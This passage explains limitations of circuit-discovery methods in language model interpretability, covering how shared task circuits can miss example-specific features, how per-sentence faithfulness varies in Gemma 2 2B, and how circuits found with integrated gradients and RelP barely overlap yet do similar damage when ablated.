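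Combining examples into one task circuit can also leave out the most important features. In one task, the model reads about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and has to name the recipient. Removing the 256 features in the task circuit did not reduce accuracy, but removing each example's own circuit lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the name differ between examples.

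In the study of reconstruction errors in Gemma 2 2B, faithfulness also varied widely between examples when calculated separately for each sentence. For a circuit of about 1,000 nodes, the average was 0.83, but this included extreme values from sentences on which the model hardly preferred either verb, where the denominator of the ratio is close to zero. Among sentences on which the model strongly preferred the correct verb, the average was 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these sentences and failed almost completely on the others.

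The choice of attribution method also affects the resulting circuit. Li and Subramani found circuits with both integrated gradients and RelP. Across all five models, the neuron circuits from the two methods had an average overlap of only 0.16, where 1 means identical circuits and 0 means no neurons in common. Yet removing either kind of circuit did about the same damage. Compared with removing a random set of neurons of the same size, removing the circuit reduced accuracy by an extra 49% of its original value with integrated gradients and 50% with RelP. We therefore can't use this kind of test to determine which of two very different circuits better describes the model.
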